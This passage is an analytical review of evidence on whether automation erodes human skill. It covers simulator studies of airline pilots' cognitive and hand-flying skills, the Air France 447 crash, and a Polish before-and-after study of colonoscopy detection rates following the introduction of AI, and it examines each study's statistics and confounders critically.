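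The airspeed correlation is hard to dismiss as chance (p < .001), but its size is doubtful. Half of the pilots had two stall warnings or fewer and one had 13, so a few pilots who struggled badly could account for much of the correlation. The researchers looked for correlations with performance on all three faults and reported one only for airspeed. The navigation result is less reliable because it only reached the usual threshold for significance (p < .05) and was one of several relationships they tested.

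The measure of mind wandering is rough. In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler analyse fully automated arrivals in which the 16 pilots answered only 90 questions about their thoughts while flying, or five or six each. Welhaf and colleagues, cited in *How Do You Know If You Were Mind Wandering?*, concluded that as few as eight questions can measure off-task thought reliably, so the full session may have provided enough even if a single flight did not. Researchers have also seldom tested whether such questions measure what they are supposed to. Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports*, found hundreds of articles on mind wandering but fewer than a dozen studies that had explicitly set out to validate the rates people report.

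#### An earlier study of an arrival into New York

Casner and Schooler had used the same method with 18 pilots of the 747-400 in *Thoughts in Flight*, a study published earlier in 2014. The pilots flew a simulated arrival into New York's John F. Kennedy airport. They had to cross one point at 16,000 feet and another at 6,000 feet and 250 knots. They could let the flight management computer plan and control the descent, or choose when to descend and enter each altitude and speed themselves. In either case, the computer steered the aircraft from point to point. Each pilot answered eight questions about their thoughts, for 144 answers in total.

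More automation did let pilots think ahead more. Thoughts about the wider flight, such as planning, made up 56% of answers at the higher level of automation and 29% at the lower level. Thoughts about the task at hand made up 27% at the higher level and 50% at the lower. Task-unrelated thought hardly differed, at 18% and 21%.

Mind wandering depended more on how the flight was going. Pilots reported it in 21% of answers when they were on their way to meeting an altitude or speed target, and in 7% when they were about to miss one. They reported it in 25% of answers when neither pilot was operating the automation, and in 2% when one of them was. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian reported a partly similar result in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018), in which sixteen people supervised an autopilot that avoided obstacles. Their minds wandered about as often with a more reliable autopilot as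 with a less reliable one, but mind wandering did affect their engagement with the task.

Mind wandering was associated with success in the New York study and with errors in the Memphis study. Both findings can be true because the first study compared moments and the second compared pilots. Together they suggest that pilots let their thoughts drift when they have attention to spare, but that those who drift more often cope less well when the automation is gone. Neither study shows that mind wandering causes skill to fade.

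The New York evidence is also limited. Pilots chose their own level of automation, and only 24 of the 144 answers came from the lower level. The 7% figure is two answers out of 28. In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler acknowledge that pilots may have under-reported mind wandering, that they did not measure awareness directly, and that both levels of automation were fairly high. They expect minds to wander more on long real flights than in a short, demanding simulation.

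#### Missed altitude calls

*Vigilance impossible* covers other flights by the 16 Memphis pilots, mostly as the monitoring pilot, who watches while the other pilot flies. The monitoring pilot must call out certain altitudes as the aircraft approaches them. Casner and Schooler found that the pilots missed 35 of the 142 calls that were due (25%). They made 82% of the calls when they were only monitoring, but 42% when they were also talking or operating equipment.

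At the highest level of automation, pilots reported thinking about something unrelated to the task in 21% of their answers when they were responsible for flying and in 41% when they were responsible for monitoring. The physical work was similar in both roles, so Casner and Schooler suggest that being the monitor may itself make pilots feel less involved.

Skill decay does not easily explain the missed calls, because the calls are very simple and pilots make them on every flight. Distraction and wandering thoughts can evidently cause errors in people who know exactly what to do, and may account for some of the navigation errors too. When a pilot reads out a descent and then does not begin it, a lapse of attention seems at least as likely as a lost skill.

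### Weak performance and the inference of decay

Experienced pilots performed poorly on some cognitive tasks in the Memphis study, but it does not show that they had once performed them better. Casner and colleagues infer the decline from the pilots' early training, their lack of recent practice and earlier research on forgetting.

Nobody had tested these 16 pilots before they spent years with automation, and the study had no comparison group of pilots who still navigated by radio beacon. Such a group would have shown how many errors pilots in regular practice make on the same flight, since they probably make some. Volz's thesis, *Cognitive skill degradation: Analysis and evaluation in flight planning*, came closer to this design by comparing people who relied on automation to different degrees. The Memphis study could not compare even its own pilots this way on VOR navigation, because none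 of them practised it.

Some of the pilots may have responded poorly to the instrument faults because they had never learned to diagnose them, not because automation had eroded the skill. Three of the 16 did not report considerable early training in dealing with puzzling instrument readings. Casner told Inside Science, "We're not really teaching how to plan for investigating and troubleshooting."

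The pilots' hand-eye skills may have held up better than their cognitive skills because the pilots used them more, not because such skills are harder to forget. Casner and colleagues present hand-eye skills as lasting without regular practice, but 11 of the 16 pilots at least sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on, while none practised VOR navigation.

The two sets of tasks may also differ in difficulty. In the hand-eye tests the computer still held the route, while in the navigation test pilots had to manage the route themselves near an unfamiliar airport, with a copilot who would not point out mistakes. Even so, the published counts suggest a moderate difference of degree. In total, pilots missed 34 of 336 targets on raw data (10%) and made 27 errors in 160 opportunities when navigating (17%). If the paper's text is right about speed on the missed approach, the raw-data figure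 falls to about 7%. These totals count all errors equally, although being thousands of feet too high or below the minimum altitude is more serious than being slightly too fast.

Still, the pilots had probably lost some navigation skill. They had spent about 27% of their flying time in aircraft without a flight management computer, or about 4,800 hours for a pilot with the average total, so most of them had probably navigated competently by other means for years. They also did worst on the kind of work that people forgot fastest in earlier experiments. The study cannot show how much skill they lost or how much of the loss automation caused.

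Later accounts often leave this uncertainty out. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, reports that extensive use of automation "causes pilots to lose proficiency" in some cognitive skills. Two papers from 2026, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite the study as evidence that cognitive flying skills degrade under automation. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, are more careful, noting that the evidence from aviation and colonoscopy does not isolate the mechanism and that nobody has shown whether a change in practice alters people's later ability to detect errors on their own. But they also say that unaided performance has weakened in both professions, and there is no earlier measurement of these pilots to support that.

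Casner and colleagues qualify the more reassuring half of their results. They expect hand-eye skills to last only if pilots first learned them well, and they warn that the findings may no longer hold if airlines or flying schools reduce training in basic control and instrument scanning. All 16 of their pilots had practised raw-data flying extensively when they were learning. A pilot who trained mostly with the flight director on might have much less skill to retain.

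## Whether hand-flying skill fades too

Casner and colleagues tested a single group of pilots, so they could not tell whether pilots with more recent hand-flying practice would have done better. Researchers in Britain and Germany have made that comparison in simulators with the autopilot and flight director off. Both groups found that pilots with less recent practice flew less precisely, which suggests that hand-eye skills fade too. The two groups disagree about which part of the flying suffers.

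### Recent practice and airspeed control

In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a mainly short-haul airline. They averaged 5,887 flying hours. In the previous month, each had flown from zero to ten manual approaches, three on average. Ebbatson counted an approach as manual if the pilot disconnected the autopilot before the final approach or soon after it began.

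The pilots flew a 737 simulator in cloud with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. They started fast and level, and had to slow down over a short distance. They then followed the instrument landing system's localiser, a radio beam that marks the line of the runway, and its glideslope, a beam that marks the descent path. At the bottom of the descent they could not see the runway and had to climb away. Ebbatson measured how far the aircraft strayed from the intended path and speed, and how much the pilot moved the controls. Skilled pilots tend to make smaller inputs because they anticipate what the aircraft will do.

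Total flying hours did not predict any of these measures, but recent practice predicted some. After adjusting for total hours, pilots who had flown more manual approaches in the past month held a steadier airspeed on the approach (r = −.44, explaining about 19% of the variation). They also tended to make smaller control inputs. Recent practice was not significantly related to how well they followed the localiser or glideslope, or to their speed when climbing away.

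Poor speed control is dangerous near the ground. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 whose crew switched off the flight director while approaching East Midlands airport and continued on raw data. The pilot let the speed fall too far and had to raise the nose unusually high to slow the descent, and the tail struck the runway.

Ebbatson concluded that recent practice matters more than long experience of flying older, less automated aircraft. The statistical support for this is weaker than it appears. The p-values for recent practice match a one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit and makes significance easier to reach, while those for long-term experience match an ordinary two-sided test. With two-sided tests throughout, five of the 12 correlations with recent practice would remain significant, compared with six for long-term experience. Ebbatson also examined about 70 measures, so a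 few should reach significance by chance. The airspeed result would remain significant in a two-sided test (p of about .003), and it is the only one of the five that measures what the aircraft did rather than how the pilot moved the controls.

The direction of causation is also unclear, because pilots partly choose how often to disconnect the autopilot, and those who control speed well may disconnect it more often. Ebbatson tested each pilot at one point in time, and recommended following pilots as they move from older aircraft to highly automated ones.

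### Short-haul and long-haul pilots

Ebbatson expected to see a larger effect among long-haul pilots, who land much less often. Haslbeck and Hoermann included them in *Flying the Needles*, which tested 126 pilots whom a European airline had picked at random. Random selection matters here because confident pilots may be more likely to volunteer. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, reanalysed the same flights and list the averages for each group:

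| Group | Pilots | Age | Flying hours | Landings in past 30 days | Years since flight school |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers (A320) | 39 | 30.1 | 3,438 | 16.1 | 5.8 |
| Short-haul captains (A320) | 30 | 43.0 | 11,276 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Long-haul first officers (A340) | 28 | 36.4 | 7,204 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| Long-haul captains (A340) | 29 | 49.8 | 14,969 | 3.5 | 24.4 |

Each pilot flew a simulated approach to Munich in gusty wind, with cloud down to 270 feet. The autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the localiser and glideslope than short-haul pilots. A pilot's fleet was the strongest predictor of precision, and recent practice predicted it better than total hours or time since flight school did. Age does not easily explain the result, because the short-haul captains were older than the long-haul first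 officers.

*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), an earlier experiment from the same research group, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. Some of the same pilots probably took part. The captains' average tracking error was about two and a half times as large as the first officers' on the localiser and more than twice as large on the glideslope. Group and error had a correlation of .73 for the localiser and .74 for the glideslope. These effects are very large, but they would be smaller across all pilots because the study compared only the most and least practised groups.

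Seven of the 27 captains (26%) and two of the 30 first officers (7%) went outside the licensing limits for the approach. The difference between the groups falls just short of statistical significance (p of about .07 by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts). Those seven captains would have failed a licence check, which is more serious than "rustiness".

Besides recent flying, the two groups differed in training and aircraft type. In their last two simulator training sessions, the captains had worked more on operational decisions, while the first officers had reportedly practised manual flying. The A340 is also more than four times as heavy as the A320. Airbus designed the two aircraft to handle alike, and Haslbeck and colleagues assume that pilots can fly both with similar precision, but they acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of practice from that of aircraft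 type.

Habit may also explain some of the lost precision. In *Stirring the Pot*, 78% of short-haul pilots' glideslope results showed continual correction, compared with 57% for long-haul pilots, who more often left a small deviation alone. All the pilots had instructions to fly as accurately as possible, but a pilot who is used to tolerating small errors may still be able to correct them.

The full title of *Flying the Needles* states that flight deck automation erodes fine-motor skills, but its comparison does not test this directly, because both fleets are highly automated. The groups differed in how often they landed, and a long-haul pilot who flew every approach by hand would still get only two or three a month. A 1995 study by Veillette came closer to a direct test. According to Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, it found that pilots used to automated flight decks strayed significantly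 further from the ideal path when flying by hand than the comparison group did.

### Comparing these results with Casner's

These results contradict Casner's less than they seem to. Casner's error limits were wide enough that a moderate loss of precision could have gone unnoticed. The Boeing 747-400 is also a long-haul aircraft, so the Memphis pilots may have landed about as rarely as the A340 pilots, and Casner had no short-haul group to compare them with.

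Ebbatson's airspeed result fits the Memphis study. In Casner's results table, about two-thirds of the targets that pilots missed on raw data were speed targets. Ebbatson also agrees with Casner that pilots can follow the beams to the runway without much recent practice. But Haslbeck and Hoermann's long-haul pilots were worse at following the beams. One possible reason for the disagreement is that Ebbatson's pilots averaged 25 flights a month, so even those who rarely flew a full manual approach were flying often. Tracking may suffer only when pilots fly very few approaches of any kind. The difference between the A320 and the A340 could also explain the disagreement.

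The long-haul pilots in the German research had all trained as professionals and still landed two or three times a month, and the captains in the 2014 experiment had four simulator sessions a year. That was apparently not enough to keep them as precise as their short-haul colleagues. These results are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that pilots need only occasional practice to keep hand-eye skills they once learned well.

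Pilots can misjudge their own flying, so their opinions are not conclusive evidence of whether hand-flying skill fades. In Ebbatson's sample, 77% thought that operating a highly automated aircraft had made their manual flying worse. But Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010) reported that airline pilots flew basic instrument manoeuvres below the US standard for an airline transport pilot and had rated their skills higher than their performance justified. Lubold and colleagues also noticed discrepancies between what pilots thought they had done in the simulator and what they had actually done.

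### Flight planning with and without a tablet

None of these hand-flying studies measured the same people before and after a period of automated work. *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning* (Volz and Dorneich, 2020) did so for a cognitive task. Volz's 2018 thesis, which appears to describe the same experiment, gives the details.

The participants were undergraduates with no experience of flight planning. They learned to use an E6-B, a hand-held calculating device, to work out headings, speeds, times and fuel. They then answered six questions in each of five sessions, two weeks apart. Volz assigned them at random to work by hand every time, to alternate between the E6-B and a tablet version, or to use the tablet in the three middle sessions. Every group worked by hand in the first and last sessions. Of the 59 students who started, 46 finished. The table gives the percentage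 of correct answers:

| Group | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 73 | 53 | 53 | 54 | 50 |
| Alternating | 75 | 90 (tablet) | 45 | 95 (tablet) | 47 |
| Automation | 78 | 95 (tablet) | 97 (tablet) | 97 (tablet) | 37 |

The automation group's score fell by 40 percentage points and the manual group's by 20, a difference that just reached significance (p = .045). Their final scores did not differ significantly. The clearest differences in the last session were that the automation group took longer (10.1 minutes, compared with 6.8) and rated the workload about twice as high.

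Volz assigned the groups at random, so the experiment is better evidence about cause than any comparison between working pilots. It indicates that using the tablet did not preserve the students' ability to do the calculations by hand. Every group kept doing the task during the eight weeks between the first and last sessions, so the experiment does not show that the tablet did any harm beyond replacing practice.

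The experiment also applies more to beginners than to experts. The students learned the method in a single training session, and most of the manual group's decline happened in the first two weeks, before automation could have played a part. Nobody told the students which answers were wrong, so they may have kept repeating their mistakes. An experienced pilot might forget much more slowly.

The alternating group is the closest parallel so far to endoscopists who work both with and without AI. These students used the E6-B every four weeks and finished at 47%, almost level with the manual group, which used it every time, though they reported a higher workload. There were too few students to prove that alternating is just as good, but there is no sign that switching between the two methods causes a large additional loss of accuracy.

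Volz also interviewed pilots about flight planning. They said they estimate an answer themselves and compare it with the software's, which is the kind of reasonableness check an overseer needs to make. Volz classed estimation and calculation as especially vulnerable to decay, mainly because beginners find them difficult. Volz predicted this decay but did not measure it, although estimation was also among the skills that seemed weaker in Lubold's lapsed pilots.

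### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had probably blocked the three pitot probes used to measure its airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain had left the cockpit, so two copilots had to fly by hand. They stalled the aircraft, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

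Haslbeck and colleagues cite the crash as an example of inadequate manual flying skill. In BEA's *Final Report* (2012), the French accident investigators reached more complicated conclusions, involving handling, diagnosis, displays and training.

The copilots of Air France Flight 447 handled the aircraft poorly from early on. They had difficulty controlling it at high altitude in turbulence, and the inputs of the copilot at the controls made the situation worse, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012). AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* describes excessive roll inputs and a sharp nose-up input.

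BEA thought the crew also probably never understood that they had simply lost their airspeed readings. They did not recognise the stall either, although a warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the investigators' conclusion that the crew therefore took no action that could have saved the aircraft.

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, is too steep. The A330 did not show this angle directly to its pilots, so even a well-practised pilot would have had to infer the stall from the warning and other instruments while the airspeed readings were unreliable.

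The Los Angeles Times' *Probe of Air France crash in Atlantic blames pilots, training* (2012) reports that BEA also blamed the errors on poor training for highly automated aircraft. If the copilots had never properly learned to fly by hand at cruising altitude, or to recognise a stall there, their errors are not evidence that those skills fade.

The crash therefore shows that this crew lacked skills the situation demanded, but not that automation had eroded those skills. Showing erosion would require evidence that the same pilots could once have coped, or that similar pilots with more hand-flying practice do better in the same emergency. Nearly all the pilots in Casner's study also followed a false airspeed reading until the stall warning, so the difficulty was not unique to this crew.

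Accidents are also a biased sample, because they exclude crews who cope. Ebbatson describes another A330, also a highly automated aircraft, whose flight control computer malfunctioned in 2008 and pitched the nose down during the cruise. The crew disconnected the autopilot and recovered by hand, and Australian investigators praised their flying.

These difficulties also affect accident counts. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, identified 73 events between 2010 and 2024 in which crews of commercial jets lost control. Poor manual flying, late recognition or improper control inputs contributed to 41 (56%). This category mixes handling errors with diagnosis errors, and the count does not compare pilots by how much they had practised.

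Leonidov also uses a formula for skill decay to calculate how often pilots should train. One of its inputs is a 30% loss of cognitive skill over four months. At that rate, a pilot would fall below Leonidov's minimum of 80% after about two and a half months. Leonidov attributes the 30% loss to Casner and colleagues, but they measured no such loss, and the four-month gap comes from the 1971 experiment.

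### Manual control and anticipation

Pilots seem to keep the basic ability to control an aircraft for a long time, but precision and speed control appear to need more frequent practice. The claim that pilots keep their hand-eye skills and lose their cognitive ones is therefore too simple. Most of the long-haul captains stayed within licensing limits some 25 years after flight school, with only a few landings a month. The evidence on precision and speed control comes from comparing different pilots, not from tracking the same pilots over time.

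Some of the loss in hand-flying skill may be cognitive. Expert pilots told Ebbatson that they rely on a mental model of how the aircraft will respond, which lets them act early and leaves attention free for other instruments. Speed control depends heavily on this model, because a large jet responds slowly and a change of thrust also moves the nose. Ebbatson suggested that weaker mental models could explain the poorer flying, but did not measure them separately from control of the aircraft.

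It is more defensible to distinguish between keeping an aircraft steady, a skill that lasts well, and anticipating what it will do next, which pilots need for both precise hand-flying and navigation. The 1971 experiment is still the best evidence that cognitive skills fade faster after the same time without practice, and airline pilots also practise some of them less. A pilot who can still fly a steady approach by hand may therefore be unable to navigate without the computer or diagnose a failed instrument.

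## The Polish study of colonoscopy before and after AI

Most research on working pilots compares different people, because nobody tested the same pilots before and after years of automated flying. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) instead compared how often the same doctors found adenomas in colonoscopies done without AI, before and after their clinics introduced computer-aided detection (CADe). The adenoma detection rate (ADR) fell by six percentage points. It is much less clear that AI caused the fall, because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme partway through and the study had no comparison clinics without AI.

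### Three months before and three months after

The study took place at four Polish endoscopy centres taking part in ACCEPT, a randomised trial of AI in screening colonoscopy. The centres introduced CADe between 25 November and 14 December 2021. After that, the system switched on or off automatically according to the date, so doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. CORDIS's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy for Cancer Prevention*, a European Commission report on the project, describes a pilot in Poland with more than 1,000 screening participants but gives no detection rates.

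Budzyń and colleagues looked instead at the centres' diagnostic patients, who had come because of symptoms, for follow-up or for other medical reasons. Their colonoscopies followed the same schedule for AI use. The researchers reviewed records from 8 September 2021 to 9 March 2022, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after CADe arrived to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to it. This left 795 colonoscopies from before CADe, 648 from afterwards with the AI off, and 734 from afterwards with it on. The main comparison is between the first two groups.

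Nineteen doctors, 16 physicians and three surgeons, performed the colonoscopies in the study. Each had already done more than 2,000, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. They had learned to find adenomas long before they had AI, so any loss of skill among them would be deskilling rather than never-skilling.

### Sixty fewer patients per 1,000

Before they began using CADe, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, with the AI off, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference is 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* cites an earlier version of the result, with a rate of 22.1% instead of 22.4%.

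In 1,000 colonoscopies, the doctors would have found a growth in 284 patients before and 224 after. That is 60 fewer patients, or about one in every 17 examined, and the confidence interval runs from 16 to 105 fewer. The table converts the study's other measures in the same way:

| Per 1,000 colonoscopies without AI | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma or cancer | 284 | 224 | .0089 |
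| Adenomas found | 540 | 430 | .071 |
| Advanced adenomas found | 62 | 63 | .92 |
| Patients with cancer | 8 | 12 | .35 |

Only the change in the ADR is statistically significant. The total number of adenomas fell by a similar proportion, about a fifth, but the drop narrowly missed significance. The number of advanced adenomas hardly changed, but they are so rare that the confidence interval runs from about 30 fewer to 30 more per 1,000, a change of roughly half the starting number in either direction. Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist at the University of Pennsylvania, offers patients some reassurance in UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, noting that doctors found no fewer cancers and that cancers and large polyps are easier to see than small growths. But the whole comparison included only 14 cancers, too few for the study to detect a moderate change.

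If the link Corley found between doctors' ADRs and later cancer applied here, a six-point fall in ADR would mean about a 20% higher risk of interval cancer. But the risk would rise only if the doctors were missing adenomas they used to find, and the ADR could also have fallen because the later patients had fewer adenomas.

Among patients with at least one adenoma, the average number found was almost unchanged, at 1.91 before AI was introduced and 1.92 after. Doctors who overlook more adenomas should also miss more second and third ones, which would tend to lower this average. A fall in the share of patients who have adenomas could leave it unchanged. The result is therefore evidence for a change in the patients, but only weak evidence, since the confidence interval includes a fall of up to 0.34.

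### Differences between centres and doctors

The ADR fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts. The later figures and the confidence intervals in this table follow from the paper's counts:

| Centre | Before | After | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 (−17.4 to 0.6) |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 (−10.3 to 8.7) |
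| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 (−21.4 to −2.8) |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 (−11.9 to 4.2) |

Only Centre 3's fall is statistically significant on its own. (The paper prints the upper end of the confidence interval for this fall as a rise of 2.8 points, but the counts give a fall of 2.8.) Without Centre 3, the ADR fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, which is no longer significant (p of about .08).

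ADRs fell most at the two centres where they were highest at the start. Siddique takes this to mean that the best performers are at the greatest risk of deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that centres with a low ADR had less room to fall, and also raise the possibility of regression to the mean. A centre with an unusually high rate in one period has probably had some luck, such as a run of patients with many adenomas. Its rate will tend to drop in the next period even if its doctors are just as skilled as before.

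Regression to the mean probably doesn't fully explain the 12-point change at Centre 3. Judging by how much the centres differed at the start, it would account for only about two of those points. But the four centres' changes don't differ from one another by more than chance would produce (p of about .34 in a standard test), so there may be no real difference between centres to explain. Regression to the mean can't easily explain the overall fall either. The four centres were in the study because they belonged to ACCEPT, not because they had high ADRs, so good luck at one should roughly cancel bad luck at another.

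Results for individual doctors are even less certain. Most had a lower ADR afterwards and four had a higher one. Each doctor performed an average of only 42 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 34 without AI in the later one. With so few, chance alone could move a doctor's rate by up to about 20 percentage points in either direction. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist at Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia, told GI & Hepatology News that his own ADR might vary by 8% or more by chance in such a small dataset.

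The ADR of the five women among the doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which was not statistically significant. The women performed about a quarter of the later unaided colonoscopies but accounted for about two-thirds of the shortfall in detections. They had started well above average, so some regression to the mean is likely here too. The ADR fell by 8.3 percentage points among surgeons and by 6.1 among physicians. Among patients, it fell in women of all ages and in men under 60. It rose by 1.6 points in men aged 60 and over, although that estimate is very imprecise.

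### What else changed that winter

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme from 1 January 2022 until December. Going by calendar dates alone, about two-thirds or more of the later period at each centre fell after the suspension began. The true share is higher because the researchers excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with CADe available. The study's comparison of colonoscopy before and after AI is therefore very nearly a comparison of colonoscopy before and after the suspension began.

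With no screening to do, the centres took more diagnostic patients from the waiting list, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggests that this increase could itself have lowered the ADR by leaving doctors with less time or more fatigue. He adds that a new technology often changes how a clinic works in other ways, which the study did not measure.

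The doctors may not have been busier, however. If diagnostic patients took the places of screening patients, the total workload may have stayed about the same. The count of 795 is also puzzling, because the four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 colonoscopies although their earlier periods differed in length by almost three weeks. Independent clinics that counted every eligible patient would be unlikely to reach such similar totals, and their later totals vary much more. If each centre supplied a sample of about 200, the apparent doubling is weak evidence about workload. Margaret Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, that the Polish paper does not establish whether all the later AI-off patients were randomly assigned to that group.

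A change in the kind of patient is at least as plausible as a change in workload. People from a waiting list may be less urgent cases than those the centres would otherwise have seen. This is hard to check from the records, because the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones.

The later patients were younger (median age 59, compared with 62), and more of them were men (45%, compared with 38%) and had sedation (82%, compared with 77%). Budzyń and colleagues argue that having more men and more sedation should have raised the ADR, which makes the fall more striking. Men did have adenomas more often, but in the study's own data, patients with sedation were no more likely to have an adenoma found. The later patients' younger age should have lowered the ADR, which was 14.8% in patients under 60 and 35.6% in those aged 60 and over.

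### What the adjustments can exclude

To adjust for these differences, Budzyń and colleagues used a regression model that included patients' sex, whether they were over or under 60, and whether they had alarm symptoms such as bleeding or weight loss. The model also allowed underlying ADR to vary between doctors. After adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma in a colonoscopy done without AI were 0.69 times as high after AI was introduced as before (95% interval 0.53 to 0.89). The unadjusted figure was 0.70, so the recorded differences between patients explain almost none of the fall.

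This is evidence that the ADR did not fall merely because the later group had more patients under 60, and that the fall was not caused by doctors with low ADRs doing more of the later work.

The model cannot fully adjust for differences it has no data on. It treats a 61-year-old and an 85-year-old alike, and it does not include how long a patient had waited or how worrying the symptoms were. Zhou therefore expects that some confounding remains. She is especially concerned about the lack of data on withdrawal time, which would show whether doctors were rushing their searches.

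The suspension of screening is even harder to adjust for. A regression can separate the effects of two causes only if they vary independently, and almost every patient in the later period came after both the arrival of AI and the suspension, so further adjustment of the same data would not separate their effects. Sánchez also lists seasonal variation as a possible explanation, since the earlier period ran through autumn and the later one through winter.

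Budzyń and colleagues answer that they kept the study short, and that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much over a few months for other reasons. This makes a slow trend a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a change in national policy on a particular day. It also weakens their case, because if these doctors' skills are so stable, it is harder to believe that a few months of part-time AI use reduced their detections by a fifth.

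### The detection rate with AI on

In a supplementary analysis, the doctors found an adenoma in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%) with the AI on. This was higher than their 22.4% without AI in the same months, although the difference could easily be due to chance (p of about .20). It was lower than the 28.4% they found before they had AI. After adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma with AI on were 0.80 times the odds before AI (95% interval 0.63 to 1.02), a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

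If doctors had become worse only at working without AI, their results with it should have been better than before. The pooled randomised trials put the benefit of CADe at about 21% in relative terms, which would have taken the doctors from 28.4% to about 34%. Suppose instead that something had lowered detection by the same proportion in every examination, with or without AI. The rate without AI would be 22.4%, and CADe would raise it from there to about 27%. The table compares these predictions with the results:

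| Patients with an adenoma found, per 1,000 | Before AI | After, AI off | After, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction if doctors got worse only without AI | 284 | 224 | 344 |
| Prediction if detection fell in every examination | 284 | 224 | 271 |
| Observed | 284 | 224 | 253 |

The confidence interval for the observed 253 is about 222 to 285, which fits a fall in every examination well but does not fit a fall confined to AI-off days. The predictions depend on how much CADe helps. If its benefit were as small as in the trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, the predictions would be 228 for a fall in every examination and 289 for a fall confined to AI-off days. The result would then come close to fitting both, given the uncertainty in the earlier rate.

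A general fall of this kind could happen without anyone losing skill. For example, if 400 of every 1,000 patients had an adenoma before the suspension and doctors found it in 71% of them, they would report 284. If only 315 in 1,000 patients from the waiting list had one, the same doctors, still finding 71%, would report 224 without AI. If CADe raised the share they found to about 80%, they would report 253. These results match the study's three figures.

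Less care per procedure would produce the same numbers. If 400 in 1,000 patients still had an adenoma but doctors were hurrying, they might find adenomas in 56% of those 400 without AI and 63% with it. Deskilling would also produce these numbers if the loss carried over into examinations with the AI on, which is quite possible because CADe can mark only what the doctor brings onto the screen.

Data from the AI-on patients don't show which of these happened, because those patients had the same doctors in the same months as the AI-off patients. A comparison with similar clinics that had no AI that winter could have shown this. If ADR had also dropped by about six points at those clinics, AI would not be the cause, and if it had stayed level, the case for deskilling would be strong. The drop could also have a mixture of causes, and the data don't show how much each contributed.

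Budzyń and colleagues assume that doctors came to rely on the AI and became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they had to decide without it. That alone would mainly affect detection on days without AI, so the 25.3% adenoma detection rate with AI is hard to explain unless CADe adds very little. They do suspect that its benefit is smaller than the trials indicate.

### Did earlier trials have weakened control groups?

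Budzyń and colleagues doubt that control groups in randomised trials of CADe receive ordinary care. These trials compare patients examined with AI to patients examined without it. If the same doctors examine both groups, and using AI weakens their unaided work, then the control group gets worse care than patients did before the trial, and AI looks better than it is. If this effect had lowered the control groups' results in the pooled trials by the full six points, the average gain of eight points would shrink to two.

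The researchers cite their own data as support. In a trial conducted in the later months, AI would have appeared to raise the adenoma detection rate (ADR) from 22.4% to 25.3%. They argue, however, that the change over time shows the doctors had become worse at detecting adenomas without AI.

This argument, like the claim of deskilling, assumes that nothing except AI lowered the unaided rate. In the example with fewer adenomas among the later patients, 22.4% is what ordinary care would have found in those patients, and the rise to 25.3% is a real benefit. The 28.4% comes from a different group of patients. The Polish data therefore support the idea of weakened controls only if the deskilling is real, and they cannot serve as separate evidence for it. Zhou adds that the idea is hard to support without checking the design of each trial, including whether the doctors who examined the control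 patients had used AI.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori returned to the point in the journal's December 2025 issue. Replying to letters, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), they noted that many observational studies had found no benefit from CADe. Zhou reports that at her own hospital the ADR was 40.1% with CADe and 41.8% without. Weakened controls could explain why randomised trials look better than observational studies, but not why the trials disagree with one another. The seven-hospital trial found almost no benefit, although its control group could presumably have been weakened in the same way.

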